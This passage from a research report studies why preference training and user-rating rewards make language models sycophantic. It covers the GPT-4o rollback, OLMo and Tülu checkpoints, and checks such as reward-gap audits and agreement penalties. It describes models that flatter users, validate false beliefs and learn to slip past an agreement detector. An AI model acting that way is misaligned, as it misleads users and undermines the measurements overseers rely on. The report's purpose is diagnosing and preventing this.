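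In its final stage, Tülu 3 was also trained on its own answers, with verifiable rewards, and its opinion score rose by only 1.5 points. The contrast is only partial, because the score had already reached 92 percent and the two models differ in nearly everything else.

### What a change between checkpoints can't isolate

Moving from OLMo 3's DPO stage to its final stage changes where the answers come from, but also the prompts, the source of the scores, the training algorithm and the amount of optimization. Any of these could raise or lower sycophancy. The studies also did not measure how far each stage moved the policy, so a small change in sycophancy could mean that the stage was harmless or that it changed the policy very little.

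The order of the stages also matters, because each stage starts from the model the previous one produced, and a test already near its ceiling can't show a further increase. Ettinger and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on their reasoning model with and without a DPO stage first, which would separate the effects of the two stages, but they compared benchmark scores rather than sycophancy. For the chat model, the developers ran the final stage from two DPO candidates and chose which result to release based on benchmark scores, answer length and informal testing. The difference between two published checkpoints may therefore partly reflect that selection. Each pipeline was also run only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

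Models with similar averages can also have different weaknesses. Huang and Cai found that models trained from the same base gave in on different questions, and that a model's own DPO checkpoint best predicted which ones.

Sycophancy that a model shows before its own preference stage may still come from another model's preference training. Yang and colleagues point out that other companies' frontier models, which had themselves been through preference training, wrote much of the fine-tuning data. OLMo 3's developers, for instance, replaced older example answers with new ones from GPT-4.1. Qwen3-32B, the teacher behind OLMo 3's increase in sycophancy, is also a post-trained model. Offline training can clearly make a student more sycophantic, but the teacher may have become sycophantic through on-policy training, in a pipeline whose data and checkpoints outsiders can't inspect.

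## What happened when a deployed model learned from user feedback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered and validated users far too readily. The case resembles the pattern this report describes, because OpenAI had trained the model on its own answers, with a new reward based on users' ratings, and its usual pre-release tests looked good. But the company changed several things at once and has not published a comparison showing which was responsible.

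### The update and the rollback

Most of what is public comes from two OpenAI posts, the short *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 29, 2025) and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025). OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it had decided that the model's behavior was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began returning users to an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

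The behavior was mostly validation rather than agreement with false claims. OpenAI describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, gives a milder example. A user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential."

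According to the longer post, OpenAI fine-tunes a pretrained model on example answers written by people or existing models, then runs reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. The reward combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and OpenAI sets their relative weights.

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations) and more recent data. One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial.

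### What the tests showed

OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of behavior, generally looked good. "Offline" here means that the finished model was tested on a fixed set of prompts, and is unrelated to offline training. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare it with the current one, users seemed to like the update.

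Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, add that engineers built many candidate versions and A/B tested a handful. One version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. User approval was used twice, as a reward during training and again to choose among finished models. The A/B result is therefore weak evidence that the model was sound, because a test that counts thumbs-up ratings will tend to favor a model trained to earn them, whether or not its advice has improved.

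People who tried the model by hand were less impressed. In OpenAI's account, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a clearer warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found HH too eager to validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, the company released the model because its metrics looked good.

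Neither post mentions checking the ratings for a bias toward agreement. The tests that missed the problem examined the trained model, not the data. The case therefore shows that a sycophantic model can pass a developer's evaluations, but it isn't an example of a data audit missing sycophancy.

Such an audit would have been difficult in any case, because a thumbs rating applies to a single answer, so the data contain no mixed pairs. An auditor could compare the ratings of agreeing and correcting answers to similar questions, but the users who received corrections might differ from the others in other ways, such as how often they were wrong or how readily they rate answers.

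### What OpenAI reported and what it inferred

OpenAI knows what it changed and when, but its longer post gives only a tentative explanation of why those changes made the model sycophantic.

| Statement | Basis |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs ratings | Reported |
| Each change looked beneficial when tested separately | Reported, without figures |
| Offline evaluations and A/B tests looked good | Reported, without figures |
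| Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had been restraining sycophancy | Inferred ("we believe") |
| Users' ratings amplified the shift | Inferred ("likely") |
| Memory makes sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

The explanation is plausible, and a small calculation shows how it could work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main reward favors correcting answers by 0.3 and users' ratings favor agreeing answers by 0.5. If the ratings make up 10 percent of the total reward, the total favors correcting answers by 0.22. With β = 0.2, training then reduces agreement with a mistaken user from 5 percent to 1.7 percent. If the ratings make up half of the total, it favors agreeing answers by 0.10, and agreement rises to 8 percent. The total reward starts to favor agreement once the ratings' share passes 37.5 percent, although neither signal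 has changed. In either case, an audit of the comparisons behind the main reward would correctly find that raters prefer corrections.

Changes that pass separate tests can also turn the combined lean positive when they are made together. If the lean starts at −0.22 and each of three changes adds 0.1, any two leave it negative, but all three raise it to +0.08.

Employees apparently reached a firmer conclusion than the company published. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, teams that examined HH after the rollback found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. That supports OpenAI's inference, but nobody has published the analysis behind it. OpenAI could settle the matter with an ablation, retraining the model with the same recipe minus the thumbs reward and comparing the two models on the same sycophancy test. Without that test, the result could be due to the new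 reward, the other changes, a combination of them, or chance variation between training runs. The effect of memory is easier to isolate because the company could switch memory off in the same model.

The GPT-4o update provides evidence that controlled experiments lack, because the ratings behind it came from people with their own questions and motives. In the experiments with simulated users described earlier, researchers decided what would earn a good rating. The case also includes the release decision, and it shows that a large developer's full review can fail to stop the problem. In an experiment, however, researchers can change only the reward, repeat the run, and measure sycophancy before and after. OpenAI published no such measurements for this update, so the size of the change is unknown.

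### One round of feedback

Reinforcement learning makes the updates on-policy, but it doesn't require collecting human feedback repeatedly. Users could not have rated HH before the A/B test, so the ratings used in its training must have come mainly from conversations with earlier versions. OpenAI has not explained how it turned those ratings into scores for new answers, though the usual method is to train a reward model on them. Neither post describes retraining HH on ratings of its own answers, and the rollback began three days after the rollout finished. The public evidence suggests that OpenAI trained HH in one round on user feedback, updating the model many times during that round.

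A slower feedback loop could also run between releases, because users' ratings of one version can help train the next. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year since its launch. The shorter post describes thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of shaping the model, but the longer one calls the reward based on them an addition, so earlier versions may have used the ratings in some other way.

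There are also signs that sycophancy had begun to rise before HH. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the March version, GG, as one of these updates. OpenAI returned its users to GG, which it had called more balanced. It didn't go back further, partly because that would have lost gains in math, science and coding.

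Two sycophantic updates in a row could result from compounding, but they don't prove it. The odds of agreement multiply across rounds when each round uses the last checkpoint as its reference, but OpenAI's description implies that each update restarts from a pretrained model, which would prevent this multiplication. Sycophancy could still carry over through users' ratings or through example answers that an earlier model wrote.

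### Why users' ratings may favor agreement

The strongest evidence about what users reward comes from a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which tested both models and people. They first gave 11 models 11,587 prompts and, among the answers that took a clear position, measured the share that endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The 49 percent gap between models and people cited earlier comes from this test. On general advice questions, people endorsed the action 39 percent of the time. The paper's chart shows how far each model was from that baseline, and the average difference is 48, so the gap appears to be in percentage points, which would put the models near 87 percent.

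The models also endorsed the user's conduct in 51 percent of cases where an online forum had judged the user to be in the wrong, and in 47 percent of cases that described a potentially harmful action. One such user considered copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

The second part involved 2,405 participants in the United States. In two experiments, about 1,600 people imagined themselves in a dispute where the forum had found them at fault, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticized their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed either to affirm or to criticize their conduct. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so the setup is closer to a thumbs rating than to a side-by-side comparison.

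| Affirming replies compared with critical ones | Difference |
|---|---|
| Rated quality of the reply | 9 to 15% higher |
| Trust in the model | 6 to 9% higher |
| Willingness to return to it | 13% higher |
| Belief in being right, after discussing a real conflict | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship, after discussing a real conflict | 10% lower |

The preference for the affirming chatbot is modest, as it is in datasets of human comparisons. In the experiment on real conflicts, its quality rating was 0.46 points higher than the critical chatbot's on a seven-point scale. The paper's confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If ratings were roughly normal, a randomly chosen rating of the affirming chatbot would be higher than one of the critical chatbot about 59 percent of the time, close to the 58 percent found in HH-RLHF. A 59 percent preference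 corresponds to a reward gap of nearly 0.4.

The comparison is loose, because some participants may have been right about their conflict and deserved support. Cheng and colleagues also compared affirmation with disapproval, without a neutral condition, after finding that people often took neutral replies as approval. Part of the effect may be a dislike of criticism. The researchers did not train a model on the participants' ratings, so they measured the incentive but not its effect on a policy. *Social Calibration of Sycophantic AI*, a reply in *Science*, calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals derived from user preference," which is a stronger claim than these experiments support.

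Participants often described the affirming chatbot as objective, fair or honest. If users mistake agreement for impartial judgment, asking them to rate honesty instead of satisfaction may not remove their bias toward sycophantic answers.

The findings also complicate OpenAI's first proposed remedy, which was to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. If the company measured satisfaction by whether people came back, the new signal could have the same bias as the old one, because affirmation made participants more willing to return and HH's users did return more often. The experiments with simulated hindsight suggest that users' judgments would be more informative after they learn how the advice turned out.

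But users don't all want the same thing. The people in the A/B test liked HH, but ChatGPT's most vocal users complained as soon as it reached everyone. The test averaged over many ordinary exchanges, while the complaints focused on the worst ones. Praise that seems pleasant in one answer may also become irritating after a week. Other users were strongly attached to GPT-4o. *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved* (Schechner, 2026) reports that one began to cry on learning that OpenAI planned to retire it.

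### Rewards and tests since the rollback

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavior problems block a launch even when A/B results were good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

When training GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI also scored the model's answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and made that score part of the reward, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers from the main model were 69 percent less common for free users and 75 percent less common for paying users.

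This drop is the opposite of what happened with the April update, and it fits the theory that whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on the reward. But GPT-5 was a new model with many other differences, so the drop doesn't show how much effect the sycophancy score had. If similar graders supplied both the reward and the test results, the test would miss any forms of sycophancy that the graders overlooked during training.

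User preferences still influence GPT-5 through its router, which decides which model answers a question. OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals that include how often users prefer each response and when they switch models. The router doesn't write answers, but it could in principle learn to favor a more agreeable model. In the system card's section on sycophancy, OpenAI doesn't say whether it still used thumbs ratings as a reward when training the models themselves.

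Commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report.

That same month, OpenAI introduced evaluations of emotional reliance, and its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) described an update developed with more than 170 mental health experts. Outside researchers have also found improvement since GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarizes an October 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. These tests cover some of the most harmful kinds of validation, but not whether a model gives up a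 correct answer when a user pushes back.

### A habit that spread between models

In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI later documented a similar failure involving a harmless habit. Its models had increasingly used goblins and gremlins in metaphors, and the company traced this to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of the goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in other responses.

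To find the cause, OpenAI compared answers that the model wrote to the same task during training, some with creature words and some without. In 76 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with creature words higher. This is similar to measuring a reward's preference on pairs where only one answer has a feature, except that the model being trained wrote the answers and the team already knew which feature to look for.

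The reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was active, yet creature words increased by nearly the same proportion when it was not. OpenAI also describes a loop in which a rewarded habit appears in more answers, some of those answers become fine-tuning examples, and the next model learns the habit from them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing creature words. Supportive answers rewarded in one setting could spread to others in the same way, though OpenAI did not investigate sycophancy in this case.

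The goblin case is better evidence of a repeated loop than the GPT-4o update, but neither case has an ablation. GPT-5.5 used creature words more than its predecessor even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. Its training began before OpenAI found the cause, so the increase could have come from the reward, the recycled answers or both.

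## Checks that could catch the problem before or during training

OpenAI traced the goblin habit by comparing the rewards for its own model's answers with and without creature words. Before training, a team could make the same comparison between answers that agree with the user and answers that don't.

An audit of fixed comparisons can miss a lean toward sycophancy because it has too few mixed pairs, averages over dissimilar slices, or uses a dataset that lacks the answers the policy will write. The measures below address different parts of this problem, and some only limit the damage from an undetected lean.

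| Measure | Reason for a miss that it addresses | Main cost | Tested on sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score agreeing and correcting answers with the reward | All three, if the prompts cover the right slices | Writing prompts and grading answers | Partly, with best-of-N |
| Find the questions on which the last checkpoint gives way | Averaging | About half a GPU-hour per checkpoint | Yes, on moral verdicts and factual claims |
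| Extract features from pairs of answers | Missing answers | Text embeddings and some model calls | Only for related traits, such as omitted criticism |
| Penalize agreement in the reward | None (it offsets a known lean) | A reliable agreement detector | Yes, with best-of-N |
| Restart each round from the initial model | None (it limits compounding) | Less total optimization | Not with preference training |
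| Retrain the reward model on fresh human labels | Missing answers | New labels every round | No |
| Match the sycophancy of the models that write the pairs | Missing answers, in offline training | Testing each model | Yes, on pushback |

### Scoring the reward before training

The procedure below builds on the way Shapira and colleagues measured reward gaps, with changes to deal with its weak points.

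1. Write prompts in which the user is mistaken. Include false claims, pushback against a correct answer and accounts of bad conduct, and assign each prompt to a slice in advance. Keep a separate set in which the user is right. (One of Shapira and colleagues' templates has the user tentatively suggest the correct answer, and agreeing with that isn't sycophancy.)
2. Sample the current policy, perhaps 64 times per prompt, and have a grader mark which answers agree. This gives the starting rate of agreement.
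3. Add agreeing and correcting answers until every prompt has enough of both. Shapira and colleagues had two different models write them under instructions, so that one model's habits would not determine the result. To separate agreement from warmth, write both kinds in a warm and a plain version, and compare only answers with the same tone and similar length.
4. Remove the writing instructions and score every answer with the reward that training will use. If that reward has several components, include all of them at their planned weights, because a change in the weights can reverse the lean.
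5. For each prompt, subtract the average score of the correcting answers from that of the agreeing ones. Average these gaps within each slice, and calculate the standard error from the spread between prompts.
6. Apply best-of-N to the policy's own answers at N = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and check whether agreement rises.
7. Repeat all of this after every round, using the new policy's answers and the reward model for the next round.

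Step 6 needs no extra samples. If n answers to a prompt are ranked from the lowest reward to the highest, the answer at rank i is the best of N random draws with probability

C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(n, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Adding up these probabilities for the agreeing answers gives the expected rate of agreement at each N.

Suppose a team writes 400 prompts, 140 about the user's conduct and 260 about facts, and collects 16 agreeing and 16 correcting answers to each. Scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1, so the gap for a single prompt has a standard error of √(1/16 + 1/16), or 0.35. The policy starts at 5 percent agreement, and β is 0.2. (All of these numbers are invented.)

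| Slice | Average gap (95% interval) | Predicted agreement after one round |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | +0.50 (0.44 to 0.56) | 39% (32 to 46%) |
| Facts | −0.30 (−0.34 to −0.26) | 1.2% (0.9 to 1.4%) |
| All prompts | −0.02 (−0.05 to +0.01) | 14% (12 to 17%) |

Agreement nearly triples even though the average gap is indistinguishable from zero, because agreement on factual prompts can fall by only 5 points while agreement on conduct prompts can rise much more. The team should therefore predict the change for each slice and then average the predictions. These predictions assume that every prompt in a slice has the same gap and that rewards for agreeing responses have the same spread as rewards for correcting ones.

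Producing the 12,800 scores takes only computing time, and they estimate the overall gap much more precisely than the 200 mixed pairs from human raters did in the earlier example. But the scores measure the reward model, so they don't show whether the raters share its bias, which matters when choosing a remedy.

Shapira and colleagues count the prompts on which agreement scores higher, but averaging the gaps is more reliable. With 16 answers of each kind, a prompt with a true gap of −0.3 would appear to have a positive gap about one time in five. With 64 of each kind, as in their study, this would happen about one time in 20.

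Rare answers are harder to account for. Shapira and colleagues also compared the two groups' average weights, exp(r/β), at optimization strengths equivalent to β between 1 and 0.01. At β = 0.2, an answer that scores one point higher has 148 times the weight, so an estimate from 16 answers may depend almost entirely on the best one. A team should also search for answers that agree with the user and have very high rewards, as Sharma and colleagues did when they picked the best of 4,096.

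The only evidence for this procedure comes from best-of-N sampling, where the sign of the gap predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall. No published study appears to have recorded such a prediction and then trained a policy to test it.

The procedure also doesn't work directly for DPO on fixed pairs, because DPO has no separate reward model to score with. The team could train on a sample of the pairs and test the result, but a small pilot can be misleading. Training on 10,000 of OLMo 3's pairs hardly changed how often the model gave in to users.

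### Finding the questions where a model gives way

A model may defer to the user on some questions and not others, so a team with a limited budget has to choose which questions to test closely. Huang and Cai examined whether an earlier checkpoint or a related model could help make that choice.

They used the 240 accounts from their test of moral verdicts. For each account, they compared how often the released Tülu 3 70B dropped its verdict after a contrary opinion and after a neutral remark. The target was the 48 accounts (one fifth) where the contrary opinion increased that rate the most.

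| How the 48 accounts were chosen | Precision | Correct choices, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 70B's own DPO checkpoint | 0.90 | 43 |
| A sibling model, using its answer probabilities | 0.50 | 24 |
| A sibling model, using its written replies | 0.46 | 22 |
| Chance | 0.20 | 10 |
| Accounts on which verdicts change most without pressure | 0.00 | 0 |

Siblings, which are models that other developers trained from the same base, can differ greatly on a single question. In one account, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. After a contrary opinion, the chance that Hermes 3 8B would drop its verdict rose from 12 to 94 percent. For Meta's chat model, which has the same base, the chance rose only from 49 to 60 percent.

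The zero in the last row partly reflects how sensitivity is defined. If a model already changes its verdict after a neutral remark, pressure can't increase the rate of changes much. Huang and Cai caution that tests without pressure may still be useful.

The 0.90 is limited evidence of forecasting ability, because only the final reinforcement learning stage separates the DPO checkpoint from the released model, and that stage barely changed where the model gave way. It supports reusing a list of questions after a light final stage, but it doesn't show that a team can predict what preference training will do. On a related measure, predicting from the checkpoint before Tülu 3 70B's preference stage removed 69 percent of the error that remained after accounting for behavior without pressure, compared with 98 percent for the DPO checkpoint and 44 percent for the best sibling. In OLMo 2 32B, most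 of the pattern of where the model gave way formed during the final reinforcement learning stage, so a list from its DPO checkpoint would have been out of date.

Rebuilding the list after every round takes little compute. Huang and Cai's behavioral measurements took about 390 GPU-hours for 741 checkpoints. A team should still test a random sample of questions, because the listed questions don't measure how often the model gives way overall. The researchers supplied the first verdicts, and some were wrong, so not every changed verdict in this study was sycophantic.

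### Reading features from answers and rewards

Both of these checks require the team to know that it is looking for agreement. The method of Movva and colleagues does not require this. It breaks the difference between two answers into recognizable features. It learns 32 features from text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), about four of which are active in a typical pair. A language model then names each feature, and another model checks the name against 300 pairs. A regression estimates how each feature affects the raters' choices, after adjusting for length.

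Only the regression uses the raters' choices, so a team can run the earlier steps before paying for labels and check whether the two answers in each pair differ in ways related to agreement. If they don't, the team can sample different answers before having them labeled.

The method has two serious limits for detecting sycophancy. It embeds answers without the prompt, so it can't determine whether the user was right. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. The method can therefore find a preference for optimism or praise, but probably not for endorsing false claims. Its features account for about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting choices, so they don't explain everything raters respond to.

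Some features can appear only after the policy has written new answers. For example, if the old dataset has no courteous answers that accept a mistaken point, its pairs can't produce a feature for them. A team could rerun the method on pairs from each new policy, using the reward model's choices instead of the raters'. Even then, 32 features will describe common differences better than rare ones. The rarest of the paper's main examples occurs in 4 percent of its dataset, but an agreeing style that starts in one answer out of 2,000 can come to dominate the policy's answers under strong optimization.

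Movva and colleagues showed that acting on a feature can help, though they did not try this for sycophancy. They relabeled Chatbot Arena comparisons in which voters had voted against refusals of harmful requests, which improved safety scores by 37 percent without reducing overall performance.

Other researchers look for features inside the reward model, which reads the prompt as well as the answer. A forum post, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, identifies the features that most raise or lower the reward of a 7-billion-parameter preference model, partly to check that it doesn't reward sycophancy. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses GPT-4o to describe each feature from the texts in a preference dataset that activate it. Fresh answers matter here too, because the descriptions depend on which texts the researchers supply.

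### Penalizing agreement

A team that finds a lean toward agreement can try to cancel it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement. On prompts where the user is mistaken, it replaces the reward with

r(x, y) − λ · A(x, y)

where A is 1 if the answer agrees and 0 if it doesn't. With β as the weight of the KL penalty, the size of the correction is

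λ = max(0, β · log(M_agree / M_correct))

M_agree and M_correct are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers, as defined in the earlier analysis. Subtracting λ from an agreeing answer's reward multiplies its weight by exp(−λ/β), which makes the two averages equal and keeps the odds of agreement the same as in the reference model. If the reward already favors correction at that β, λ is zero and training proceeds as usual. Theorem 6 states that the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would have produced, among all policies that agree no more often than the reference model.

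With a uniform lean of 0.2, λ is 0.2. In the earlier case of rare excellent agreement, where the average reward favors correction by 0.19, λ is zero at β = 0.2 but 0.34 at β = 0.1. A team that strengthens optimization therefore has to recalculate the penalty.

The correction prevents an increase but doesn't remove the reference model's existing sycophancy. Calculating λ separately for every prompt is also impractical, so Shapira and colleagues propose a single penalty that holds average agreement at its starting level. In the 400-prompt example, a penalty of about 0.28 would keep average agreement at 5 percent, but agreement about conduct would rise from 5 to 14 percent while agreement about facts fell to 0.3 percent. Separate penalties for the two slices would avoid this.

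A more basic objection is that the policy can learn to exploit the detector that supplies A. As Shapira and colleagues acknowledge, users often imply their views, and soft endorsement can be hard to distinguish from neutrality. Suppose the lean, β and λ are all 0.2, but the detector misses one agreeing answer in ten because of its wording. After five rounds, each using the last checkpoint as its reference, agreement would rise from 5 to 45 percent. Nearly all the agreeing answers would use wording that the detector misses, so the detected rate would fall from 4.5 to 2.6 percent. A team should therefore measure sycophancy with a different grader from the one it uses in training, and have people read some of the answers that the detector does not flag.

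Theorem 6 is a result about ideal optimization. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty, and they leave open whether it would preserve more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder penalty.

Papadatos and Freedman had already tried a similar penalty. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect markers of sycophancy in the reward model's internal activations, and used its output to lower the reward. Optimizing this corrected reward made several open models less sycophantic. According to Shapira and colleagues, that test used best-of-N. It shows that a detector can be accurate enough to help, but selecting among a limited number of answers gives a policy little opportunity to exploit the detector's errors. OpenAI's use of a sycophancy score in GPT-5's reward is closer to the on-policy training discussed here, but the company published no comparison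 with a model trained without the score.

### Limiting a lean that nobody found

Restarting each round from the initial model, with that model as the reference, stops a fixed bias toward agreement from compounding, but it also gives up optimization that improves answers in other ways. If the team compensates with a smaller β, agreement can grow just as much, so restarting helps only if the team also limits total optimization.

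The experimental support is indirect because Roe and colleagues did not test sycophancy in their DPO runs. They also defined amplification as a rise of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, so scores could still have risen in a run they classed as stable.

Retraining the reward model on human judgments of new answers can correct its errors on unfamiliar answers, but not a bias that the raters share. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, the judge kept rewarding a bias, which grew for four rounds despite both retraining and restarts.

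The new labels can also serve as an audit if the team collects them efficiently. When a policy agrees 5 percent of the time, only 9.5 percent of random answer pairs are mixed, with one answer that agrees and one that doesn't. An audit needs 780 mixed pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 55 percent preference for agreement, which would take about 8,200 random pairs. If the team instead samples answers for each pair until it has one of each kind, it needs to label only 780 pairs. It should record how often agreement wins before retraining, and have some raters check the facts.

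For offline training on pairs from two teacher models, a developer can measure how often each teacher gives in to the user and avoid pairings in which the preferred teacher gives in much more often than the rejected one. If many models wrote the answers, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* averages their rates separately for preferred and rejected answers, weighting each model by how many of those answers it wrote. This takes one test per model and no trial training run.

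Matching the two teachers on how often they give way to pushback has the most direct evidence of the measures for limiting a lean toward sycophancy, because swapping the teachers' labels greatly changed OLMo 3's sycophancy. Matching doesn't guarantee success, since which teacher got which label also mattered for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, which gave way at nearly the same rate. Teachers matched on pushback may also differ widely on another form of sycophancy. Matching can also conflict with the reason for using teachers of unequal capability, since the more capable one was often more sycophantic.
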